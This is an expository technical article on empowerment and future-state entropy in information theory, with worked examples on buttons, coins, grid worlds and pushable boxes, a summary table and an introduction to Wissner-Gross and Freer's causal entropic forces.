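# Empowerment and future-state entropy: control over futures compared with the diversity of futures

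## What future-state entropy and empowerment measure

Future-state entropy and empowerment are quantities from information theory that describe the possible futures of an agent, which is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal or a robot. Two television screens illustrate the difference between them. One screen receives no station and shows static. Its next picture could be any of an enormous number of dot patterns, and nothing the viewer does affects which one appears. The other screen has a remote control with eight buttons, each of which brings up a different still picture, so only eight futures are possible, but the viewer chooses among them.

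Future-state entropy measures how widely the possible futures spread, whatever causes the spread. Empowerment measures how much of that spread the agent's own actions can determine. Television static has far higher future-state entropy than a remote control that selects one of eight pictures. But the static gives the agent no empowerment, while the remote control gives it three bits (a bit is the information in a choice between two equal alternatives, and three such choices pick out one option in eight). Researchers have used quantities of both kinds to drive agents that have no particular task, because it seems good to have many futures open. However, "open" can mean either that nobody can tell what will come or that the agent can pick.

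### The spread of an agent's futures

At each time step, the agent is in some state s, which describes both the agent and its surroundings, and takes one action from a fixed set. The world then moves to a new state, which depends partly on the action and partly on other factors, and the agent senses the result. The horizon n is the number of steps before the outcome is assessed. The n actions taken over those steps form the action sequence A, and the state at the end is the future state S′. Capital letters denote random variables, and lowercase letters denote their particular values.

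Two sets of probabilities then describe the situation. The first, p(s′|a,s), is the chance of ending in s′ when the agent starts from s and carries out the sequence a. Information theorists call a table of this kind a channel, because it describes a telegraph line equally well: the sender puts in a, the receiver gets s′, and noise on the line may garble the message. The second, p(a|s), is the chance that the agent picks the sequence a in the first place. Multiplying the two and adding up over all action sequences gives the predictive distribution,

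p(s′|s) = Σ p(a|s) p(s′|a,s),

which is the forecast of someone who knows the state and the agent's habits but not what the agent will do this time.

Entropy puts a number on how spread out such a forecast is:

H(S′|s) = −Σ p(s′|s) log₂ p(s′|s).

The term −log₂ p is the surprise of an outcome with probability p. An outcome with probability one half carries one bit of surprise, and one with probability one eighth carries three. Entropy is the average surprise. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, also describe it as the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. A certain outcome has zero entropy, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a fair coin has one bit. Ten equally likely outcomes, the example in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), have about 3.32 bits.

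The predictive future-state entropy, H(S′|s), depends on both the world and the agent's action probabilities, p(a|s). With the same screen and remote, the entropy is three bits if a viewer presses the eight buttons at random and zero if the viewer always presses button three. A claim that a state has high future-state entropy must therefore specify how the agent acts there. One can assume that all actions are equally likely, use the agent's actual habits, or choose the p(a|s) that gives the largest attainable predictive entropy. The choice makes no difference for the static, because the buttons don't affect the picture.

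Future-state entropy also depends on what counts as a different state. Suppose a frame of static has a million dots, each independently black or white with equal probability. Its entropy is a million bits if the state records every dot, and zero if the state records only that the screen shows static. Empowerment also depends on how states are distinguished. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists a "resolution convention" among the things one must fix before empowerment has a value, along with the horizon and the dynamics of the agent's sensors and actuators.

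### Subtracting what the actions leave open

Suppose the forecaster also learns which action sequence the agent has chosen. The remaining uncertainty, averaged over the sequences the agent might choose, is the residual entropy H(S′|A,s), a conditional entropy. It is zero bits for a button that always brings up the same picture and one bit for a button that sets off a fair coin toss. Some of this entropy comes from process noise, which is randomness in how the world moves, and some may come from observation noise, which is randomness in how the agent reads the state it has reached.

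Mutual information is the amount by which learning the actions improves the forecast. Its definition compares, for every pair of an action sequence and a future state, how likely the future is given the action with how likely it was before:

I(A;S′|s) = Σ p(a|s) p(s′|a,s) log₂ [ p(s′|a,s) / p(s′|s) ].

If pressing a button makes its picture certain where the chance had been one in eight, the ratio is eight and the logarithm is three bits. To see how this relates to entropy, write the logarithm of the ratio as a difference of two logarithms and take the two sums separately. In the sum that contains log₂ p(s′|s), the logarithm does not depend on the action, so adding up over the actions turns the weights into p(s′|s) and leaves the predictive entropy. The sum that contains log₂ p(s′|a,s) is, for each action sequence, the entropy of its outcomes with the sign reversed, and averaging over sequences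 gives minus the residual entropy. Hence

I(A;S′|s) = H(S′|s) − H(S′|A,s).

For the static, this is a million bits minus a million bits. For the remote control with random pressing it is three minus zero.

Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, conclude from this identity that variability "only counts in the empowerment if it can be specifically caused by the agent." They add that an agent drawn to end-state entropy alone would have a reason to sit in front of a white-noise screen. The subtraction removes that reason because the noise adds equally to both terms. By the data-processing inequality, garbling an outcome can never raise the mutual information, even if it widens the spread of futures. The subtraction does not favour dull places as such. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the two terms together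 can hold an agent in a fairly small area, provided that it can switch from there among many states with predictable results.

Mutual information alone does not establish influence, because it is symmetric. Knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the future state by as much as knowing the future state reduces uncertainty about the actions. If a viewer who has memorized the broadcasting schedule presses the buttons of a dead remote control in time with it, the button presses correlate perfectly with the pictures but cause none of them. Salge and colleagues therefore treat the actions as interventions in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, which means setting the action from outside, independently of everything else, and seeing what follows. The difference of entropies measures an effect only if the probabilities p(s′|a,s) describe the results of such interventions. Observational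 data can supply these probabilities only if one can rule out a common cause of the action and the outcome, and any influence of the outcome on the action.

Future-state entropy and empowerment both differ from predictive information, which *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby) defines as the mutual information between the past and the future of a time series. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) lists predictive information and empowerment as separate motives that one might give an agent. Television static has very high future-state entropy but no predictive information. A film on an endless loop has plenty of predictive information for a viewer who walks in at an unknown point, but that viewer has no empowerment.

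### Empowerment as a capacity

Mutual information still depends on the agent's habits. The viewer who always presses button three gives a forecaster nothing to learn, so for that viewer I(A;S′|s) is zero, and yet it would be odd to say that the remote control had stopped working. Empowerment removes the dependence by taking the best case over every possible way of choosing actions:

E(s) = max over p(a|s) of I(A;S′|s).

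In communication theory, this maximum is called the channel capacity, the most information a sender can transmit through a channel on average per use. A reliable light switch has a capacity of one bit, and a disconnected switch has a capacity of zero. Having many actions does not by itself give an agent high empowerment. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perceived result has zero empowerment, while one that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has one bit.

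Empowerment E(s) never exceeds the largest predictive entropy that any action distribution can attain. Let q be an action distribution that achieves the maximum in the definition of E(s). Then E(s) equals the predictive entropy under q minus the residual entropy under q. Since the residual entropy cannot be negative, E(s) is at most the predictive entropy under q, which is at most the largest attainable value.

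The ceiling on empowerment is the largest attainable predictive entropy, so empowerment can easily exceed the predictive entropy under a particular habit. The button-three viewer, for example, has a predictive entropy of zero and an empowerment of three bits. Under the action distribution that spreads the futures widest, the mutual information equals the ceiling minus the residual entropy, which is the noise that remains under that distribution. E(s) is at least as large as this mutual information, so it falls short of the ceiling by at most the residual entropy. When there is little noise, empowerment is therefore close to the ceiling.

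The number of possible action sequences also limits empowerment. Because mutual information is symmetric, it also equals the entropy of the actions minus their remaining entropy once the future is known. It therefore cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of action sequences, which is n log₂ k for k actions per step over n steps. For example, a viewer with eight buttons can get at most three bits from one press, however varied the static is.

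The second fact concerns worlds without chance. If every action sequence has one certain outcome, then

E(s) = log₂ (number of states the agent can reach in n steps).

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) adapts a short proof from Salge and colleagues that, when outcomes are certain, the maximum mutual information is log₂ N, where N is the number of reachable states. The residual entropy is then zero under every action distribution, so mutual information equals predictive entropy. The entropy of a distribution over N states is at most log₂ N, and reaches that value only when all N are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence for each reachable state and choosing evenly among those. Choosing evenly among all action sequences would not work in general, because several sequences may end in the same state (left then right,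 or right then left), making that state too likely.

When the agent's actions alone determine the outcome, empowerment equals the largest attainable predictive entropy. The two can differ only when something else also affects the outcome. Entropy computed under another action distribution, such as one that makes all action sequences equally likely, may still differ from empowerment, but that difference comes from the choice of distribution and has nothing to do with control.

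With noise, such a simple count no longer works, and the maximum has to be calculated. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, from 1972. It starts with all action sequences equally likely and measures how far the outcomes of each sequence depart from the average over all of them. It then raises the probability of the sequences that depart most, lowers the others, recomputes the average and repeats until the probabilities settle. Suppose a remote control has three buttons, where the first brings up a cat, the second a dog, and the third one or the other at the toss of a coin. The third button's outcomes match the average, so its probability shrinks towards zero, while the first two share the rest equally and yield one bit. At the optimum, all the sequences still in use are equally far from the average, and this common distance is the capacity. In Ji and colleagues' version, which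 builds on this picture, the agent chooses among whole policies, and empowerment is the radius of the region of future-state distributions that the agent can bring about.

### Why empowerment entered the literature

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, proposed empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). Designers of adaptive systems usually have to write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations, for each system and task. Living things partly avoid this problem through homeostasis, because an organism that keeps its temperature and blood sugar within bounds always has a nearby signal for what to do next. But the variables chosen differ from one branch of life to another. The Hertfordshire group wanted a measure that was local, so that an agent could compute it without knowing the whole world or waiting for a long history, and universal,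 so that the same formula applied to any body in any niche.

Their examples all concern options. In the board game Othello, players do well to keep their mobility, the number of moves available, high. Status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. They argue that when one does not know what to do, a decent rule of thumb is to seek more of whatever widens the choice, which they summarise as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." Information theory suited the purpose because it can be used to count distinguishable options regardless of what they mean.

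They also argued from biology that natural selection gives sparse feedback and a single wrong move can be fatal. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) later noted in *Keep Your Options Open* that evolving populations are tiny compared with the space of possible behaviours, so an organism would benefit from a guide that works before any specialised drive has evolved. This is a hypothesis about evolution, and Salge and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that neither their chapter nor the wider work on empowerment had settled it. They also described a limit on using empowerment in engineering. An agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state with low empowerment, even if that state is the goal somebody wants it to reach.

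In the original definition, the channel runs from the agent's actuators to its own sensors. This choice follows the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals see the world in terms of what they can perceive and do in it. Even a large effect adds nothing to the agent's empowerment if the agent cannot sense it. When the sensors capture the full state, the original definition agrees with the one above, which uses the future state S′.

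### What an agent could do and what it does

E(s) measures an agent's potential to change the world, and the maximum in its definition doesn't imply that the agent chooses its actions from the maximising distribution. The 2005 paper already separates this potential from the change the agent actually makes. By 2008 the same three researchers described measuring empowerment as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, the body with all the things it could do. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), which concerns how much power people keep when machines act alongside them, calls the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state". It works like the test signal an engineer sends down a line to find out what the line can carry, which doesn't show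 what customers will say on it.

An agent's realised influence is the mutual information under the actions it actually takes. It can never exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including the agent's own. Ji and colleagues credit the distinction to Philippe Capdepuy and illustrate it with a hiker. Many trails lead down from a mountaintop, so a hiker who seeks high empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, while one who seeks high realised influence hikes down a different trail each time. Much of the machine-learning work labelled empowerment trains the second kind of behaviour, with agents learning a range of skills that have distinguishable results.

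Realised influence can be zero even when an action moves the agent a long way. Controllers based on empowerment typically calculate the empowerment of the states within reach, then take the action that leads to the state with the highest value. Tiomkin and colleagues describe their controller as using random imagined actions in the calculation but executing a fixed action. If the state determines the action, a forecaster who knows the state learns nothing more from seeing the action, so the realised influence of that step is zero bits. This zero means that the agent's behaviour did not vary, and it is not evidence that the agent's actions had no effect.

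The gap between imagined and executed actions is also inconvenient in practice, and Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026) try to close it in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*. In earlier controllers for continuous systems, the imagined actions are small random variations around doing nothing. In theirs, they are variations around the plan that the agent is about to carry out, and the controller adjusts the plan until those variations have as much effect as possible on where the agent ends up. The agent then executes the first action of the plan and repeats the process. The score still comes from maximising over imagined variations, so it describes what the agent could do from its plan rather than what it does.

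What an agent "could do" also depends on whether it can observe its surroundings while it acts. The usual definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes the whole action sequence in advance and carries it out without observing anything along the way. For example, a lamp might be equally likely to turn on or stay off in the first step, and the agent can flip its switch or leave it alone in the second. Without observing the lamp, the agent has zero bits of control over its final state, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whichever action the agent takes. If the agent can look before acting, it can choose the final state, which gives it one bit of control. In 2013 Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios, but cited an example by Capdepuy in which it raises empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer a closed-loop version, in which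 each action may depend on everything observed so far. Their version also measures control over the whole path of states, while the 2005 definition measures control over only the final state. It is never lower than the original, because the strategies it allows include fixed action sequences and the path includes the final state.

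## Buttons, a noisy screen and a grid: small worlds worked by hand

In a world with only a handful of states, anyone can work out both quantities with pencil and paper and see where they part.

### Buttons and coins

Suppose a panel has four buttons, each of which reliably brings up its own state. The empowerment equals the largest attainable predictive entropy, log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a screen instead shows one of the four states at random, whatever the agent does, the predictive entropy is still 2 bits, but the empowerment is zero. Someone who logged only the states could not tell the panel from the screen.

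Suppose next that the buttons are unreliable. Each brings up its own state with probability 0.7 and each of the other three with probability 0.1. If an agent presses all four equally often, the four states are still equally likely and the predictive entropy is still 2 bits. The residual entropy after a press is −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 1.36 bits. It is the same for every button, so the agent cannot lower it by favouring some buttons, and pressing them equally often maximises the predictive entropy. The empowerment is therefore 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd treat a controller as a communication channel and call the residual entropy a "control loss".

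Buttons that work 70% of the time keep only a third of the original control because the failures look just like successes. If the panel went blank whenever a button failed, the residual entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, which is the uncertainty about whether the press worked. The predictive entropy would rise to 2.28 bits, because a blank panel is a fifth possible outcome. Empowerment would be 1.4 bits, exactly 70% of the original 2.

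Chance can also affect the future state without interfering with the agent's control. If the agent's switch controls one lamp and a coin toss controls another, there are four possible states. When the agent uses its switch evenly, these states are equally likely and the predictive entropy is 2 bits. The coin accounts for one of those bits, so the empowerment is 1 bit. With ten coin-operated lamps instead of one, the predictive entropy would be 11 bits and the empowerment would still be 1 bit. Adding noise of this kind can raise future-state entropy without limit while leaving empowerment unchanged.

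### A safe action and a gamble

In all of these worlds, an agent can spread its futures as widely as possible and have as much influence as possible at the same time. That is no longer true when one action is noisier than another. Suppose the agent can play safe, which always leads to state 0, or gamble, which leads to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability (a Z-channel in information theory). If the agent gambles with probability q, it reaches state 1 with probability q/2. The predictive entropy grows with q and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the agent always gambles. The residual entropy is q bits, because the safe action leaves no uncertainty about the next state and the gamble leaves 1 bit. An agent that always gambles therefore has the highest future-state entropy this world allows, but its realised influence is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

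The empowerment is the largest gap between the predictive entropy and the residual entropy over all values of q. As q rises, the residual entropy grows by one bit per unit of q. The predictive entropy grows at a rate of ½ log₂ [(1 − q/2) / (q/2)], which starts high and falls to zero as the two states become equally likely. The gap is widest where the two rates are equal, which happens when the logarithm is 2 and state 0 is therefore four times as likely as state 1. Their probabilities are then 0.8 and 0.2, so the agent gambles 40% of the time. The predictive entropy is 0.72 bits and the residual entropy is 0.40 bits, so the empowerment is log₂(5/4), or about 0.32 bits.

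We can check the answer with the rule behind the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which says that at the optimum, the outcome distribution of every action in use is equally far from the average distribution. The distance is log₂(1/0.8) for the safe action and ½ log₂(0.5/0.8) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.2) for the gamble, and both equal 0.32 bits.

The agent can never force state 1 in this world. Its third of a bit of influence comes from choosing whether to rule state 1 out or leave it possible. Gambling half the time still yields 0.31 bits, so the exact value of q does not matter much until it gets close to 1, where the influence disappears while the entropy keeps rising.

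### A coin under a cup

How much an agent controls can also depend on what it knows. Suppose a fair coin has landed under a cup, and the agent can either turn it over or leave it alone. In symbols, the outcome is the exclusive-or of the coin and the action, which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. If the cup is opaque, the coin ends up heads half the time whichever action the agent takes, so the predictive and residual entropies are both 1 bit and the empowerment is zero. If the cup is glass, the agent can see the coin first and choose which side ends up on top, so its empowerment is 1 bit. Observation made the same difference with the lamp that turned on or stayed off at random, but that agent had to look partway through its plan. With the coin, the agent looks before it acts, so it can use what it sees even if it fixes its whole plan in advance.

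The blind agent keeps some control if the coin is biased. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, turning it over usually produces tails and leaving it alone usually produces heads. The blind agent then has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of empowerment, and seeing the coin adds 0.47 bits, for a total of 1 bit.

Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* uses the same world, which it calls a controlled-NOT gate, to study a different goal: lowering the entropy of a system's final state. Engineers often have this goal because they want a system to end up in one definite state. Touchette and Lloyd prove that each bit a controller learns about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could have removed without observing the system. A controller that can't see the fair coin can't lower its entropy, but one that sees it can turn over every tail and leave every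 head, which takes the entropy from 1 bit to zero. So an agent can have as much empowerment as the coin allows and use it to produce a future with no entropy.

Seeing the coin afterwards also changes the numbers. Suppose the agent acts blind, but a photograph later shows how the coin lay at the start, and the future state includes both the photograph and the final position. The predictive entropy is now 2 bits and the residual entropy 1 bit, so the empowerment is 1 bit. This is the world of the two lamps with its states relabelled. The agent still cannot choose heads, only whether the final position matches the photograph. A value of 1 bit therefore means that the agent can reliably make one binary distinction in the future state as somebody has defined it, which may not be a distinction the agent cares about.

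Knowing more about where it starts never lowers an agent's average empowerment, since the agent can ignore the information. Salge and colleagues express this as a chain of inequalities, in which empowerment with no knowledge of the starting state is at most the average empowerment with partial knowledge, which is at most the average with full knowledge. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) gives the example of an agent on an endless grid that can move up, down, left or right and then read its coordinates. The agent has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it starts, because its four actions lead to four predictable readings. If it has no idea where it starts, the next reading is completely uncertain whatever it does, and its empowerment is zero.

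Klyubin and colleagues measured a smaller effect in 2008 on a real robot, a Sony AIBO dog that lay on a desk and tilted its head at random every two seconds. An infrared sensor in the head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it, and for part of the time the researchers put a book there. Without information about whether the book was there, the robot's empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits, depending on how finely they divided the head positions and sensor readings. With that information, the range was 0.61 to 2.15 bits. They then used an evolutionary search to look for a two-state memory that maximized empowerment, using only the robot's actions and sensor readings as input. Where information about the book raised empowerment noticeably, the search tended to find a memory that recovered nearly the whole gain, so the memory was indirectly detecting the book.

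### Thirteen cells in two steps

The grid is the standard test environment for empowerment. In the version that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, the agent has five moves (the four directions and staying put), nothing happens by chance, and the future state is the agent's position. After n steps on an open floor, the agent can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, which form a diamond around its starting point. It can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits.

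An agent that moves at random falls slightly short of this value. Of the 25 possible sequences of two moves, five end at the starting cell, one by staying twice and four by moving out and back. Two sequences lead to each of the four neighbouring cells and each of the four diagonal cells, and only one leads to each of the four cells two steps away in a straight line. The entropy of these unequal probabilities is 3.54 bits, about the same as for 11.6 equally likely cells. The missing 0.16 bits are lost because random moves reach some cells more often than others, not because of noise.

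Walls reduce both quantities. In five steps the agent can reach 61 cells on the open floor (5.93 bits), 36 if it starts beside a long straight wall (5.17 bits) and 21 if it starts in a corner (4.39 bits). Random movement also spreads less evenly over the reachable cells near walls. From a corner the agent can reach six cells in two steps, which gives an empowerment of 2.58 bits. But two of its five moves run into a wall and leave it in place, and 11 of the 25 two-step sequences end in the corner, so the entropy under random movement is only 2.11 bits.

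The number of sequences grows much faster than the number of cells. On the open floor, ten steps allow 9,765,625 sequences but reach only 221 cells. In a world without chance, an agent that reaches a state once knows it can reach it again. Salge and colleagues therefore estimate empowerment by trying a random sample of sequences and counting the different end states. The estimate may be too low but never too high, and it takes longer to become accurate when random sequences rarely reach some states.

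### A quiet room and a random room

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor between two rooms. The quiet room has four buttons, each of which reliably leads to a different state. In the random room, the next state is any of sixteen with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The quiet room has an empowerment of 2 bits, and its predictive entropy is at most 2 bits, however the agent chooses among the buttons. The random room has an empowerment of zero and a predictive entropy of 4 bits. An agent that seeks future-state entropy therefore goes into the random room, and one that seeks empowerment goes into the quiet room.

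Suppose the random room has sixteen buttons. Each brings up its own state with some probability, and the remaining probability is divided evenly among the other fifteen states. If the agent presses all the buttons equally often, the predictive entropy is 4 bits however well they work, so this measure always ranks the random room above the quiet one. Empowerment rises from zero when the buttons have no effect to 4 bits when they never fail. It passes the quiet room's 2 bits when the buttons succeed about 71% of the time, and above that point the empowerment-seeking agent prefers the random room.

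The randomness may come from another agent. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* describes simulations in which an agent's empowerment falls when it interacts with another whose behaviour is hard to predict. An agent that maximises empowerment therefore keeps its distance and avoids collisions without a rule against them.

Empowerment and entropy can also rank worlds in opposite orders because of how the agent is assumed to act. To test their sampling method, Salge and colleagues considered a deterministic world with ten possible end states, where 91% of action sequences lead to one state and 1% lead to each of the other nine. Its empowerment is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, because the agent can choose to reach any of the ten. If the agent acts at random, the predictive entropy is only 0.72 bits, less than the 1 bit of a fair coin toss, which has no empowerment. Comparing the largest attainable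 entropies, 3.32 bits and 1 bit, corrects the ranking. This correction would not help with the random room, where the disagreement comes from noise.

### Boxes and mazes

Klyubin and colleagues' first experiments had no noise, so they cannot separate control from variety. They do show which places a measure of control favours and how much this depends on what the agent can do and sense. In one experiment, the researchers put a box on the open grid and computed five-step empowerment for every starting cell. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense the box's position as well as its own.

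A box that cannot move is an obstacle, and it lowers the agent's empowerment from the usual 5.93 bits (61 cells) far from the box to 5.86 bits (58 cells) near it. An agent standing right beside the box loses the box's own cell and the two farthest cells in a straight line behind it, because the detour around the box takes two extra steps. Empowerment is the same whether or not the agent can see the box, because nothing the agent does affects where the box is.

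A box that the agent can see and push has the opposite effect: empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to 7.79 bits close to it. The agent can still reach the same cells, but two paths to the same cell may leave the box in different places and so count as different outcomes. 7.79 bits corresponds to about 221 combinations of agent and box positions, which is also the number of cells an agent could reach in ten steps on an empty floor.

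The effect can be counted by hand for two steps. If the agent starts directly to the left of the box, it can still reach the usual 13 cells. But it can reach the starting cell and the two cells directly above and below the box's original position either with the box pushed or with the box unmoved, so these three cells count twice. That makes 16 outcomes, or exactly 4 bits, compared with 3.70 bits for the open floor. If the box were fixed, the agent could reach only 11 cells, or 3.46 bits.

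If the agent can push the box but cannot see it, the map is flat at 5.93 bits. The box gives way without affecting the agent's movement, so the agent cannot detect it even indirectly. Salge and colleagues stress that adding the sensor lets the agent tell apart states of the world that it could already bring about, but does not let it bring about more of them.

Now suppose a visible box wanders over the grid, out of the agent's reach, making one of the same five moves at random at each step. Over two steps, its position adds 3.54 bits to the predictive entropy, raising the largest attainable total to 7.24 bits. It adds the same amount to the residual entropy, so the agent's empowerment remains 3.70 bits. A pushable box and a wandering box both make the future more varied, but only the pushable one gives the agent more control.

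In their other experiment, Klyubin and colleagues placed the agent in a maze of ten by ten cells. The number of cells within five steps ranged from 11 in the worst positions to 46 in the best, which gives a five-step empowerment of 3.46 to 5.52 bits. They also compared empowerment with a cell's average distance to all other cells, a standard measure of centrality. The two were roughly anti-correlated, so cells with high ten-step empowerment tended to have a low average distance. This would be useful if it generalises, because the average distance depends on the whole maze, while an agent can compute its empowerment from its surroundings. The relationship fails if the maze changes character beyond the agent's horizon. Eight years later, Salge and colleagues still considered it an open question when the relationship holds.

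The two measures would also diverge in a maze with a predator. Average distance does not account for being eaten. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so empowerment there is zero. Places from which many paths lead to being eaten would then have low empowerment, because those paths all end in the same state.

### Changing the horizon and the sensor

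Empowerment in the maze also depends on the horizon. With a horizon of one step, it depends only on the walls right next to the agent and ranges from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits where all four directions are free. With two steps the range is 1.58 to 3.70 bits, and with ten steps it is 4.50 to 6.41. On an open floor, empowerment grows slowly with the horizon, and going from five to ten steps adds less than two bits. A sharper rise suggests that something new has come within reach, such as a box the agent can push.

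If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other cell, all hundred cells of the maze have the same empowerment, log₂ 100 or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. A sensor that is too detailed has the same effect. If the future state included a record of every action taken, all 3,125 sequences of five moves would count as different outcomes, and empowerment would be 11.6 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since beings who know everything and can do anything find no situation better than any other.

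In a world without chance, an agent that can stay put never loses options when the horizon lengthens, but in a noisy world it can. Suppose an agent can see a coin and, at each step, either turn it over or leave it. After each action, the coin also turns over by itself with probability 0.1. With a horizon of one step, the empowerment is 0.53 bits. With two steps, the probability of an odd number of unwanted turns is 0.18, and the empowerment falls to 0.32 bits. With ten steps, it is less than 0.01 bits. At all these horizons, an agent that turns the coin at random produces a predictive entropy of 1 bit. Empowerment falls because the agent fixes its plan in advance. If it could look at the coin again just before its last action, it would have 0.53 bits at any horizon.

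A coarser sensor lowers empowerment when it merges outcomes that the agent could have chosen between. An agent on the open grid that can read only its column has 11 possible readings after five steps instead of 61, so its empowerment drops from 5.93 bits to 3.46. Sometimes a coarser sensor removes only noise. If the agent in the two-lamp world looks only at the lamp that obeys its switch, the predictive entropy falls from 2 bits to 1 and the empowerment stays at 1 bit. If it looks only at the coin's lamp, it still has two possible readings and a predictive entropy of 1 bit, but its empowerment is zero because its actions don't affect that lamp.

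In a second paper from 2005, Klyubin and colleagues let the agent's sensor evolve. The agent lived on an endless grid around a source whose signal weakened with distance. Its sensor compared the signal at up to 20 points around the agent and reported only which point had the strongest signal. The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps, so a sensor that reported exact position would have given it 5.36 bits of empowerment everywhere. An evolutionary search looked for the sensor layout that maximized empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each point. At the source, the best layout reached 4.32 bits, the most that 20 possible readings allow. When the agent started 20 cells east and 20 cells north of the source, with the same moves available, the best layout yielded only 2.81 bits, equivalent to telling seven outcomes apart. Near the source, the evolved sensors roughly registered the agent's displacement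 from it. Far away, they registered only the source's direction, because four steps there hardly alter the pattern of the signal.

The table gives the values in bits for worlds simple enough to check by hand. For the grid worlds, the horizon is two steps.

| World | Predictive entropy, all action sequences equally likely | Largest attainable predictive entropy | Empowerment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
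| Four reliable buttons (the quiet room) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Random screen with four states | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Random room with sixteen states | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Four buttons that work 70% of the time, failures hidden | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| Four buttons that work 70% of the time, failures shown as a blank | 2.28 | 2.28 | 1.40 |
| One lamp on a switch, one on a coin toss | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
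| Safe action or gamble | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Fair coin under an opaque cup | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fair coin under a glass cup | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coin that turns itself over, one step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Coin that turns itself over, ten steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | < 0.01 |
| Ten end states, one absorbing 91% of sequences | 0.72 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Open grid | 3.54 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Corner of the grid | 2.11 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
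| Beside a fixed box | 3.13 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| Beside a visible box that the agent can push | 3.84 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Open grid with a visible box wandering out of reach | 7.08 | 7.24 | 3.70 |

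## Causal entropic forces: behaviour driven by the entropy of future paths

In the worlds above, future-state entropy and empowerment only score situations. Explaining behaviour also requires a rule that turns the score into motion. The best-known rule that uses only the diversity of futures comes from *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), in which Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that intelligent behaviour could result from a force that pushes a system towards states with more varied futures.

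### An entropic force that looks ahead

An entropic force arises because some conditions of a system can occur in more ways than others. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its molecular chains can coil up in far more ways than they can lie straight. The force is F = T∇S, where T is the temperature and ∇S is the entropy gradient, which gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest and how steeply it rises.

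Wissner-Gross and Freer apply the same idea to paths. A path x(t) is the complete record of a system's positions and momenta from the present, t = 0, to a horizon τ. They group together all paths that begin in the same state x(0), label the group X, and define its causal path entropy as

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t).

Here Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability that the system follows the path x(t) from its present state, taking into account everything the surroundings might do in the meantime. Dx(t) indicates that the integral runs over all paths, and Boltzmann's constant k_B converts the result into physical units. Apart from the units, this is the average surprise from before, but it covers the whole sequence of states and not only the future state S′ at the end. The causal entropic force at the present state X₀ is

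F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇_X S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X₀.

The constant T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets the strength of the force. T_c and τ are the only free parameters.

Anything that makes the path uncertain adds to S_c, and the formula has no separate term for actions. "Causal Entropic Forces" therefore notes that the force vanishes when the system and its surroundings are deterministic. It also vanishes when the horizon shrinks to zero, or when the dynamics are the same everywhere in space. Empowerment does not vanish in a deterministic world such as the open grid. To get any path entropy there, one has to assume that the agent moves at random and treat its moves as noise.

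### Kicks from a heat bath

In the simulations, the randomness comes from a heat bath at temperature T_r. Wissner-Gross and Freer connect the bath only to the parts of the system they want the force to act on. At short, regular intervals, friction cancels the momentum of each of these parts and the bath gives it a random kick. The kicks follow a Gaussian distribution whose spread doesn't depend on the part's position.

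From these assumptions, the authors derive a second formula for the force on a part j:

F_j(X₀, τ) = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t),

where f_j(0) is the first kick that the part receives. The formula averages the first kicks over all possible futures, weighting each by how much its future contributes to the path entropy. If kicks to the left lead to more varied futures than kicks to the right, the force points left.

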